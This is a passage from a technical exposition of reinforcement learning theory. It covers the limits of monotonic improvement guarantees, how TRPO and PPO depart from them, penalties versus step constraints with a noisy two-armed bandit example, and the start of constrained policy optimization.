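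The data must come from the policy that the new one is compared with. If the example's data came from an earlier policy that never went right, the second state would have no weight and the predicted gain would be 0.09 instead of 0.04. *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement* (Iwaki and Asada, 2017) extends the guarantee to data that come partly from another policy. For that part of the data, the penalty multiplies the distance between the new and old policies by the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The second distance does not shrink with the step, so this penalty too is linear for small steps, and it can outweigh the surrogate if the collecting policy was very different. Even data from the right policy may lack the relevant actions. The old policy in the example never goes down, so its data contain no sample of that action, which has advantage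 $-1$. An estimate that reweights the advantages of sampled actions would again give 0.09.

The algorithm must enforce the limit on the step, because the theorems concern the divergence of the updated policy, not the divergence the designer intended. If the designer plans a mixture with $\alpha = 0.01$ in the example but the optimizer returns one with $\alpha = 0.1$, the guarantee no longer applies and the expected return falls by 0.0005. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would fall by about 0.09.

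Finally, the new policy must be evaluated in the same environment that produced the data. The telescoping argument relies on this in two places. The starting values average to $J(\pi)$ only if both policies start from the same distribution of states, and $A^\pi$ scores an action correctly only if the new policy faces the same transitions and rewards that define $A^\pi$. None of the penalties includes a term for a change in the starting distribution, transitions or rewards, so an arbitrarily small update that satisfies every other premise can still lower the return in an environment where "up" no longer gives a reward of 1.

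## Trust regions: limiting how far one update may go

The penalties in the improvement theorems are so large that an algorithm that used them would barely change the policy with each update. Practical algorithms instead let the designer set a larger limit on the size of an update. The two best known are trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both usually train well in simulation, but neither keeps the theorems' guarantee of improvement.

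### What a trust region is

Achiam and colleagues define the trust region as the set of policies, among those the network can represent, whose average KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$ is at most $\delta$:

$$\big\{\pi_\theta : \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_k)[s]\big] \le \delta\big\}.$$

The update then picks the policy in this set with the largest surrogate objective. Other definitions of distance give other trust regions.

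Limiting the largest divergence in any state would fit the original theorem best, but it requires a separate constraint for every state. TRPO instead limits the average divergence, which can be estimated from the old policy's data but gives little weight to rare states. Suppose the old policy in the two-state example reached the second state once in a thousand episodes and never went down there. A new policy that went down there 99% of the time would add only about 0.005 to the average divergence from the old policy to the new one, and a typical limit is 0.01. The version of the theorem that uses average divergence accounts for such changes in its constant, which a limit on the average does not control.

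*Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* (Akrour, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2016) proves a lower bound on the gain that uses only the expected KL divergence. The bound holds under standard assumptions from trajectory optimization, where a robot's controller is a linear function of its state plus Gaussian noise, with separate coefficients for each time step. A formula gives the new controller directly, so the update meets the KL limit exactly, however nonlinear the robot's dynamics are.

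KL divergence is easier to optimize than total variation distance because it is smooth and approximately quadratic in the parameters near the old policy, whereas total variation has a kink there.

KL divergence also depends on the direction in which it is measured. TRPO measures it from the old policy to the new one, and Achiam and colleagues measure it from the new policy to the old one. The choice hardly matters for small changes. In a state with two actions, moving one action's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 gives a divergence of 0.00052 in TRPO's direction and 0.00054 in the other. But a large change can make the two values very different. If the old policy always goes up and the new one goes down half the time, the divergence is 0.69 in TRPO's direction and infinite in the other, because the new policy takes an action that the old one never took. Both directions support the same guarantee.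 *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality can bound it using either divergence.

### Why the theorem's own step is too small

In the KL version of Schulman and colleagues' theorem, the penalty is $C = 4\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest KL divergence in any state, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage of any action. At a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is about $39{,}600\,\varepsilon$.

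The total variation version can certify only steps that move at most about half a percent of the probability in any state. The KL version is similarly limited and can certify a gain only if the KL divergence is below about 0.000013. In a state with two actions, such a step could raise a probability of 0.1 to at most about 0.1015.

Schulman and colleagues used a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ in all their experiments, which is nearly 800 times larger. In the same state, this limit allows the probability to rise from 0.1 to about 0.148. The larger steps make learning practical, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a step improves the policy.

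### The TRPO update, step by step

1. **Collect data.** The agent runs the old policy and estimates the value of each action it took from the discounted rewards that followed. In a variant called "vine", the simulator returns to selected states and tries several actions from each, using the same random numbers. The comparisons are much less noisy, but the method works only if the environment can restart from any chosen state.
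2. **Build the surrogate.** The algorithm multiplies each estimated action value by the importance ratio and averages the products. Using action values instead of advantages changes the expected objective only by a constant.
3. **Approximate the problem.** For a small parameter change $x$, the algorithm replaces the surrogate by a straight line with slope $g$, and the average KL divergence by the quadratic $\tfrac12 x^\top F x$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. The best step for this simplified problem is
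$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$
4. **Find the direction.** The Atari network of Schulman and colleagues had 33,500 parameters, so its matrix $F$ would have over a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method approximates $F^{-1}g$ without ever storing $F$, because it needs only products of $F$ with vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and a tenth of the data sufficed for computing the products.
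5. **Check the step.** The line and the quadratic may be poor approximations over the full length of the step. A line search therefore starts from the full step and shortens it until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled average KL divergence is within $\delta$. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues report, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

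The line search checks the surrogate and the divergence on the sampled data. It does not run the new policy to measure its return.

| The theorem uses | TRPO uses | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty with coefficient $C$ | A fixed limit $\delta$ | The surrogate's possible error can exceed its predicted gain |
| The largest KL divergence in any state | The average over sampled states | The policy can change greatly in rare states |
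| Exact advantages | Estimates from samples | The step can go in the wrong direction |
| The policy that maximizes the bound | One approximate step | Progress may be slower, but this alone does not break the guarantee |

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge the first three departures. They tested the second by running a version that limited the largest divergence, which was feasible only for a six-parameter policy balancing a pole on a cart. This version learned somewhat more slowly than the one that limited the average divergence, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. A task that small has few rare states where the policy could change badly unnoticed, so the test is weak evidence about large networks.

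In the two-state example, the choice of $\delta$ determines whether the update improves the policy or makes it worse. Suppose the update can only mix the old policy with the flawed proposal, which always goes right and then goes down half the time. The surrogate rises steadily with the mixing fraction $\alpha$, so the update goes to the edge of the trust region. With $\delta = 0.01$, the edge is at $\alpha \approx 0.049$ and the true return rises by about 0.0009, close to the best possible for a mixture. With $\delta = 0.04$, the edge is at $\alpha \approx 0.114$ and the true return falls by about 0.0013, even though the surrogate predicts a larger gain than for the smaller step.

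### How much a trust-region step can lose

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the damage from one such step. If the new policy maximizes the true surrogate within the trust region, then

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. The proof is short. The current policy lies in the trust region and has a surrogate of zero, so the new policy's surrogate is at least zero. Only the penalty from the average-divergence theorem remains, and Pinsker's inequality expresses it in terms of $\delta$.

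With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted loss is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}$. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous when $\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is above about 0.07. Advantages in such a task can be as large as 100. Reducing $\delta$ tightens the bound slowly, because the permitted loss depends on the square root of $\delta$. If $\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a $\delta$ of about 0.000000005.

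A shorter horizon helps more. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the permitted loss is about $12.7\,\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}$ and the largest possible return is 10, so the bound is informative when $\varepsilon^{\pi_{k+1}}$ is below about 0.8. The bound explains why step size and horizon matter, but it rarely rules out a collapse at the settings common in deep reinforcement learning.

### PPO's clipped objective

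TRPO's matrix calculations are costly and awkward to combine with some network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the explicit limit with a change to the objective. PPO collects a batch of data and then takes many ordinary gradient steps on it, passing over the data several times. For each sampled action with importance ratio $w$ and estimated advantage $\hat A$, it maximizes

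$$\min\big(w\hat A,\; \text{clip}(w, 1-\kappa, 1+\kappa)\,\hat A\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\kappa$ or above $1+\kappa$ with the nearer limit. The clip range $\kappa$ is often 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The effect of clipping on a sample depends on the sign of its advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
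| Positive | Gradient raises the ratio | Gradient raises the ratio | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient lowers the ratio | Gradient lowers the ratio |

The gradient vanishes only when the ratio has moved beyond the range in the direction that improves the objective. If an update mistakenly makes a good action so much less likely that its ratio falls below 0.8, the gradient still pushes the ratio back up. The minimum in the formula preserves this gradient. Clipping without the minimum would remove the gradient in all four outer cells, and *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found that this version performed extremely badly.

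Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on the return. For the flawed proposal in the two-state example, the clipped objective is $+0.0036$, although the return falls by 0.41.

Clipping greatly improved the scores in their comparison. They trained on seven simulated robot tasks for a million steps each, with three random seeds, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average was 0.82 with $\kappa = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was $-0.39$, because one task ended with a policy much worse than the random one.

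### Why clipping does not enforce a limit

Clipping stops a sample from contributing gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the favored direction, but other samples can still move the policy. For example, the old policy of the warehouse robot from the first section takes the narrow aisle with probability 0.1, with an advantage of $+0.9$, and the wide aisle with probability 0.9, with an advantage of $-0.1$. As training raises the narrow aisle's probability, its samples lose their gradient at 0.12, where their ratio is 1.2. The wide aisle's ratio is then still about 0.98, so its samples keep lowering its probability, which raises the narrow aisle's. The gradient vanishes only when the wide aisle's probability reaches 0.72 and the narrow aisle's reaches 0.28, a ratio of 2.8. The KL divergence from the old policy is then about 0.098, nearly ten times TRPO's limit. Beyond that point the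 clipped objective is flat, so a policy that always takes the narrow aisle scores the same as one that takes it with probability 0.28.

The optimizer can also overshoot. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. If that step is large, the policy can leave the clipping range before clipping takes effect.

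In a neural network, samples from different states also affect one another through shared parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that a sample with no gradient of its own still moves further out of range if the whole batch's gradient points in that direction and the step is small enough. Optimizers with momentum worsen the problem because they keep applying earlier gradients. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, 25% to 45% met the condition for moving further out, depending on the task. On almost all tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

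Even keeping the ratio in range does not limit the KL divergence, because the ratio measures only the change in the sampled action's probability. In a state with three actions, the policy can leave that probability unchanged and move all the probability of a second action to the third. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is then infinite.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Truly PPO, checks the KL divergence instead of the ratio and adds a penalty once the divergence exceeds a threshold. They prove monotonic improvement for a version that uses the largest divergence over all states and the theorem's coefficient $C$. That version has the same solution as the original penalized problem, so the guarantee applies to the same tiny steps. The version they tested on benchmarks is a practical approximation, like TRPO.

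### Experiments on why the algorithms work

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups examined whether TRPO and PPO succeed for the reasons the theory suggests. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent learns to move robots such as a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, first measured the quality of the gradients. They compared the estimates used in standard implementations, each based on about 2,000 state-action pairs, with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. The two often pointed in quite different directions, and their correlation was sometimes zero or negative, even while the agents continued to improve. The match was worse later in training and on harder tasks.

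The learned value function was inaccurate too. It fitted its training targets well, but its predictions differed from the policy's true values by about 50%. It was still useful: agents trained without it earned little more than a tenth as much reward. A value function can reduce noise in the gradient without being accurate enough for the improvement theorem.

Ilyas and colleagues then compared the surrogate objective with the true reward at many points around the current policy, along the update direction and a random one. They estimated the true reward at each point from a million state-action pairs. The surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well early in training, but later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

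Estimating the surrogate from far more data made TRPO's update direction match the true reward much better, which suggests that TRPO's main problem was noisy estimates. PPO's update direction still consistently led to lower reward, even with the extra data.

Engstrom and colleagues asked how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the clipped objective. The standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaled rewards, normalized observations and a learning rate that falls during training. They tested all 16 combinations of four of these additions, with five random seeds each, and found that three had a large effect. They then compared the algorithms, training at least 80 agents for each algorithm on each task.

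| Average reward | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised both algorithms' scores on every task, by 132 to 557 points. Switching from TRPO to PPO had no consistent effect. With the additions, PPO scored 242 points higher than TRPO on the walker and 224 points lower on the humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm mattered little once they controlled for the additions, though the humanoid result, which favoured TRPO, is an exception.

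PPO without clipping also did well, which seems to contradict its score of $-0.39$ in the original comparison. The learning rates probably explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned them separately for each version, and the best rates for the version without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. Low learning rates also keep the steps small. In the original comparison, Schulman and colleagues varied only the clipping and penalty settings, not the learning rate.

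The measured step sizes fit this explanation. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests on the humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low for well-tuned agents. In theory, clipping allows this divergence to become infinite, but in practice the learning rate and other settings can prevent that. Changing those settings may therefore let updates leave the trust region, even if the objective stays the same.

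In experiments by Wang and colleagues, clipping helped restrict the policy and keep training stable, though it did not enforce a strict limit. They disagree with the view that clipping is unimportant, but the findings on both sides are compatible if clipping lets PPO tolerate larger learning rates.

### Convergence results from 2026

More recently, theorists have mostly tried to show that a long run of updates leads to a good policy, rather than prove that each update improves the policy.

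Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat PPO as ordinary gradient ascent with reused data, setting aside its connection to TRPO. In each cycle, the first step follows the true gradient of the return. Later steps reuse the same data after the policy has changed, so their direction is biased. The researchers prove that this bias is at most a constant $R$ times the distance the parameters have moved since the data were collected.

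For exact gradients, they then bound the smallest gradient that the algorithm meets during $N$ cycles of $K$ steps each. With a small enough learning rate $\eta$,

$$\min |\nabla J|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta N K} + \frac{\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)R^2 G^2}{6}.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap to the best achievable return, and $G$ is another constant of the problem. Reusing data helps because the first term shrinks with the total number of steps, including those that reuse data. Reuse also adds the second term, which is zero when $K = 1$ and grows with the cycle length. More cycles do not reduce this term, so close convergence requires a smaller learning rate. A second theorem covers gradients estimated from samples in randomly shuffled batches, which earlier convergence results for PPO did not include.

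The result explains why several passes over the same data can help and why too many can hurt. But a small gradient means only that small changes to the policy no longer help much, and the policy may still be far from the best one. The return may also fall during training. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, action probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters, and advantage estimates with limited bias. The proof is also for clipping without the minimum, the version that performed badly for Wang and colleagues, which drops a sample's gradient whenever the ratio leaves the range, regardless of the sign of the advantage.

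Two papers from November 2026 prove stronger results in narrower settings. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* applies the clipped objective to a planner that samples sequences of control inputs from a Gaussian distribution. It proves that the planner's true objective improves whenever the clipped one does not decrease. With a fixed covariance, the bound on the smallest squared gradient is also inversely proportional to the number of iterations. This convergence result assumes exact expectations rather than finite samples.

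*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about the problem, a PPO variant without clipping converges to a global optimum. The proof shows that repeated steps on a fixed batch come close to the exact solution of a regularized problem, and it uses a KL criterion to extend this result to the whole run. The guarantee therefore comes from solving each regularized problem accurately enough.

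### The case for a useful heuristic

Defenders of these algorithms can reply that a method need not satisfy a worst-case theorem to be useful. *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019) summarizes the findings of Ilyas and colleagues and answers that the methods do train working policies in practice. Both Schulman and colleagues and Achiam and colleagues report that trust-region steps usually improve the return, despite the approximations. The bounds allow for the worst possible environment and the worst error in every state, and real tasks are rarely so unfavourable. In the two-state example, TRPO's usual limit gave almost four times the gain of the step derived from the loosest theorem.

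This is a good argument for using the algorithms in simulation, where the next batch of data can often correct a bad update and failed episodes waste only computing time. It is weaker for a policy that already controls a physical machine, because one bad update can do damage before any new data arrive. The evidence also comes mostly from well-tuned runs on standard tasks. On a new task, the designer has to find a safe step size by experiment, and some of those experiments may cause the failures that the limit was meant to prevent.

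## Penalties and constraints: when they agree and when they do not

The improvement theorems subtract a penalty for moving away from the old policy, while TRPO limits the size of the move to a fixed threshold. The two forms are nearly interchangeable for a single update but behave differently over a whole training run, especially when the advantage estimates are noisy.

In this field, "constraint" can mean a step constraint, which limits how far one update may move the policy, or a cost constraint, which limits the expected total of something harmful, such as collisions. A designer can replace either one with a penalty, but the penalty's coefficient has a different effect in each case. A step penalty is zero at the current policy, so it vanishes once the policy stops changing, and its coefficient mainly affects how quickly and steadily training proceeds. A cost penalty stays in the objective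 to the end, so its coefficient affects which policy is optimal.

### One update: matching a threshold to a coefficient

Let $D(\pi')$ be the average KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. The penalized update maximizes $L_\pi(\pi') - \beta D(\pi')$ for some coefficient $\beta$. The constrained update maximizes $L_\pi(\pi')$ among policies with $D(\pi') \le \delta$.

Suppose $\pi^*$ maximizes the penalized objective, and let $\delta = D(\pi^*)$. Then $\pi^*$ also solves the constrained problem with threshold $\delta$. A policy with a larger surrogate and no larger divergence would have a higher penalized score than $\pi^*$, so no such policy exists. The coefficient $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which measures how much the surrogate would gain per unit of divergence if the threshold were slightly looser.

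Conversely, every threshold has a matching coefficient if the surrogate is concave and the divergence is convex. Both conditions hold when the policy is a table of probabilities that the update can set freely. They may not hold when the update changes the parameters of a neural network, so some thresholds may then have no matching coefficient.

### Why a fixed threshold is not a fixed penalty

The matching coefficient changes from one update to the next, as we can see using TRPO's approximations. TRPO approximates the surrogate by a linear function with gradient $g$ and the divergence by the quadratic $\tfrac12 x^\top F x$, where $x$ is the change in the parameters and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix.

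The penalized update maximizes $g^\top x - \tfrac{\beta}{2} x^\top F x$. Setting the derivative $g - \beta F x$ to zero gives

$$x_{\text{pen}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1} g.$$

The constrained update is the TRPO step, which also points along $F^{-1}g$ but gets its length from the threshold:

$$x_{\text{con}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1} g.$$

The penalized and constrained steps point in the same direction, and they are identical when $\beta = \sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g/(2\delta)}$. Suppose that early in training $g^\top F^{-1}g = 2$. A threshold of $\delta = 0.01$ then gives the same step as a coefficient of $\beta = 10$. If the gradient $g$ later shrinks to a tenth of its size while $F$ stays the same, $g^\top F^{-1}g$ falls to 0.02, and the same threshold corresponds to $\beta = 1$. An algorithm that kept $\beta = 10$ would now take a step with a divergence of only 0.0001.

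| | Fixed coefficient $\beta$ | Fixed threshold $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the step | $g^\top F^{-1} g/(2\beta^2)$ | $\delta$ |
| Slope falls to a tenth | Step is a tenth as long | Step keeps its length |
| All rewards multiplied by ten | Step is ten times as long | Step keeps its length |

As the policy approaches an optimum, the slope goes to zero and the penalized steps shrink with it, but the constrained steps stay at full length. Even a slope that is entirely estimation error therefore produces a full-length constrained step.

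### The penalized policy in closed form

If the update can set the action probabilities freely, the penalized problem has an exact solution in each state. Measure the divergence from the new policy to the old one, and let $\beta$ absorb the surrogate's constant factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The solution is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, e^{A^\pi(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s)\, e^{A^\pi(s,b)/\beta}}.$$

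Each action's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its advantage, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The warehouse robot takes the narrow aisle with probability 0.1, and the advantage is $+0.9$ for the narrow aisle and $-0.1$ for the other action. With $\beta = 1$, the new probability of taking the narrow aisle is 0.23. If the designer recorded the same rewards in units a tenth as large, the advantages would be ten times larger and, with $\beta$ still at 1, the new probability would be above 0.999.

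Lee (2020), in *Advanced Policies*, derives a version of this formula for a return that includes a bonus for randomness, and points out that one shared coefficient produces a different divergence in each state. In a state where the robot's two actions differ by only 0.1 in value, the same update would raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.109. A limit on the average divergence, like TRPO's, also corresponds to one coefficient for all states, so most of the divergence it allows occurs where the advantages are large. Limiting the divergence separately in every state would require a separate coefficient for each.

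With exact advantages, this update cannot lower the return, whatever the value of $\beta$. The old probabilities would score zero in every state, so the solution's expected advantage in each state is at least $\beta$ times its divergence. Since this is never negative, the return cannot fall, by the performance difference identity. Schulman and colleagues' theorem needs its very large coefficient only because it also covers policies that do worse in some states. Such policies arise when the advantages are wrong or when a network's shared parameters prevent it from setting the probabilities in each state separately. Even with exact advantages, a larger step may gain less than a smaller one. A revision of Lee's paper withdraws an earlier claim that the return rises steadily as the penalty weakens, because changes in which states the policy visits can reverse the trend.

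The formula is an instance of mirror descent, an optimization method that repeatedly maximizes a linear approximation minus a multiple of the distance from the current point. With squared Euclidean distance, mirror descent reduces to ordinary gradient steps. With KL divergence, it multiplies probabilities, and the multiplications accumulate. After $K$ updates with estimated advantages $\hat A_k$, starting from $\pi_1$,

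$$\pi_{K+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_1(a \mid s)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat A_k(s,a)\Big).$$

The policy therefore depends on the sum of all past estimates, in which independent errors partly cancel.

### Letting the algorithm choose the coefficient

A designer can fix the threshold and have the algorithm compute the matching coefficient. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, do this for robot control. Their algorithm samples several actions in each recorded state and weights them by the exponential of their estimated values divided by a temperature $\eta$, which plays the role of $\beta$. For a divergence limit $\epsilon$, the right temperature minimizes a convex function of one variable:

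$$\eta\epsilon + \eta \cdot \underset{\text{states}}{\text{average}}\; \ln\Big(\underset{\text{actions}}{\text{average}}\; e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}\Big).$$

A few gradient steps on $\eta$ per batch are enough. The algorithm then trains a network to imitate the weighted actions. This training needs its own step constraint, because it can also change how likely the network is to choose actions that weren't sampled. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same settings on 31 control tasks. That would be hard with a fixed coefficient, because reward scales differ between tasks.

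The PPO paper gives a cruder rule for adjusting $\beta$. After each update, the algorithm measures the average KL divergence. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, the algorithm halves $\beta$ for the next update, and if it is more than 1.5 times the target, the algorithm doubles $\beta$. Schulman and colleagues chose these numbers by judgement and found that they mattered little. Some updates still produced a divergence far from the target, but $\beta$ soon adjusted.

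On the seven simulated robot tasks where clipping scored up to 0.82, the adaptive penalty scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the target. Fixed coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. The best fixed coefficient did almost as well as the best adaptive rule, and the score varied little over a wide range of coefficients. These results support adaptation less strongly than the usual argument suggests, although three runs per task are too few to establish small differences.

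An adaptive coefficient makes the penalty behave like a step constraint. When the slope falls, the divergence falls below the target, and the algorithm lowers $\beta$ until the steps are long again. With a fixed coefficient, the steps would shrink as the slope falls.

### A two-armed bandit with noisy rewards

Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021) show in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* how much this difference can matter in a simple problem, a two-armed bandit with one state and two actions, called arms. The average reward is $\Delta/2$ for one arm and $-\Delta/2$ for the other, and each reward includes random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In each phase, the agent pulls arms $\tau$ times according to its current policy, estimates the gap in average reward from those pulls alone, and updates the policy. The update can be exact because there are no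 visitation frequencies to correct for and no network to train.

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the better arm and $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated gap. The penalized update adds $\hat\Delta/\beta$ to the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a small estimate causes a small change. The constrained update chooses the new probability $p'$ that maximizes $\hat\Delta\, p'$ within the trust region. Only the sign of $\hat\Delta$ affects the solution, which lies at the edge of the region unless the policy is already as extreme as it can be.

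Suppose the policy has reached $p = 0.99$ and an unlucky phase gives $\hat\Delta = -0.1$. With $\beta = 1$, the penalized update lowers $p$ to 0.989. With $\delta = 0.1$, the constrained update lowers it to 0.87. A correct estimate in the next phase then raises it to about 0.97, and the constrained policy keeps oscillating.

Unlucky phases are common. Lazić and colleagues prove that the estimated gap has the wrong sign with probability at least $\Phi\big(-\tfrac{\sqrt{\tau}\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a gap of $\Delta = 0.5$, noise of $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 20$ pulls, this bound is $\Phi(-1.12)$, or about 13% per phase. The agent attains the bound if it divides its pulls evenly. If it pulls the worse arm only once in 20, its estimate of that arm is so noisy that the probability rises to about 31%. A near-optimal policy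 that still occasionally tries the worse arm therefore makes this mistake more often than one that divides its pulls evenly.

After a mistake, the constrained policy chooses the better arm with probability at most $e^{-\delta}$, even if it chose that arm every time before. Lazić and colleagues conclude that the expected regret after $T$ pulls, meaning the reward lost compared with always pulling the better arm, is at least

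$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{\sqrt{\tau}\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\Big)\big(1-e^{-\delta}\big)(T-\tau).$$

This grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per pull never goes to zero. The penalized update's regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so its average loss does go to zero. The penalized update's log-odds are the sum of all past estimates divided by $\beta$. If the agent divided its pulls evenly, the probability that this sum had the wrong sign would fall from 13% after one phase to about 0.02% after ten.

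Lazić and colleagues ran both methods for 100 phases with gaps of 0.5 and 1 and thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The penalized method converged to the better arm in every problem. The constrained method found that arm quickly but kept leaving it, even with the larger gap, where the minimum error probability is only about 1.3% per phase.

A smaller threshold reduces the guaranteed loss but doesn't remove it. For the gap of 0.5, the formula gives a loss of at least 0.021 per pull with $\delta = 1$, but only 0.0003 with TRPO's usual $\delta = 0.01$. Agents in deep reinforcement learning also estimate their advantages from thousands of steps per update instead of 20 pulls. Lazić and colleagues attribute part of TRPO's practical success to good advantage estimates, and suggest that researchers may report the best policy of a run instead of the last.

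### What happens in larger problems

The exact penalized update is impractical with neural networks, because the agent would have to store every past advantage network and evaluate all of them at each step. Lazić and colleagues therefore compared approximations. The constrained version takes gradient steps on the surrogate until the measured divergence reaches the limit. A penalized version takes gradient steps on the surrogate minus the penalty. Two others train the network towards the closed-form policy, using objectives that are easier to optimize because they are convex in the network's outputs.

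In one experiment, the agent saw an image of a handwritten digit, guessed the digit and received a reward of 1 for a correct guess. Agents trained with the convex objectives learned much faster than those trained with the other two. The experiment mostly compares objectives and is poor evidence about constraints, because the constrained version worked best with divergence limits between 50 and 200, and even a limit of 50 excludes almost nothing.

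The control tasks are more informative. Agents balanced a pole on a cart, swung the pole up from below, or caught a ball in a cup, with five runs per method. On the balancing task, all methods came close to the best possible score, but the constrained version oscillated more with simple log-linear policies. Using neural networks instead tended to improve the constrained version. On the two harder tasks, it found good policies but tended to learn more slowly and oscillated more near the optimum. These results agree with the bandit analysis, but Lazić and colleagues say the cause is hard to isolate because the tasks also require exploration. One of the convex objectives sometimes settled on a poor policy, so not every form of the penalized approach was better.

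### The case for step constraints

The main argument for a step constraint is that a designer can choose it without knowing the scale of the rewards. A threshold of 0.01 allows the same amount of change in action probabilities whether the reward is in metres or in game points. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) replaces its penalty with a hard constraint because reward and KL divergence have no natural common scale, which makes the penalty coefficient difficult to choose.

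Experiments also support this. The natural policy gradient, an older method, takes the step $F^{-1}g/\beta$ with a fixed coefficient. Schulman and colleagues compared it with TRPO on simulated robots, using the best of several step sizes spaced by factors of three. The natural policy gradient did well on the two easier tasks, balancing a pole and swimming, but never learned to hop or walk forward. TRPO learned all four tasks. A coefficient large enough to prevent damaging steps when the slope is steep may allow almost no movement once the slope is shallow.

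The bandit result does not contradict this, because it assumes a fixed threshold, and a designer can reduce the threshold during training. Step length is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so a threshold that falls as $1/k^2$ over updates $k = 1, 2, \dots$ gives steps that shrink as $1/k$. These steps can still add up to any distance, while the effect of each mistake fades. The designer then has to choose a schedule instead of a single number, and a schedule that falls too quickly stops progress early. In practice, the designer chooses between a coefficient that depends on the reward scale and a threshold that must shrink at a suitable rate.

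### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with one or more cost functions $C_i$, each with its own limit $d_i$. The task is to find

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Linear programming solves this exactly if the process is finite and its transition probabilities are known. In the robot example, one trip in twenty through the narrow aisle ends in a collision, and the limit is 0.1 expected collisions. If the robot takes the narrow aisle with probability $p$, its expected return is $10 + 10p$ and its expected cost is $0.5p$. The best permitted policy has $p = 0.2$, with a return of 12. This policy is randomized, whereas an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

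A learning algorithm does not know $J_C$ for a policy it has not run. Achiam and colleagues observed that the same surrogate and the same error bound apply to cost as to return, except that safety requires an upper bound instead of a lower one. Adding the error term to the cost surrogate and subtracting it from the reward surrogate gives an update that, with exact quantities, neither lowers the return nor exceeds the limit, provided the first policy meets the limit. As with monotonic improvement, the steps are too small to be useful. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), their practical algorithm, drops both error terms and uses a trust region instead:

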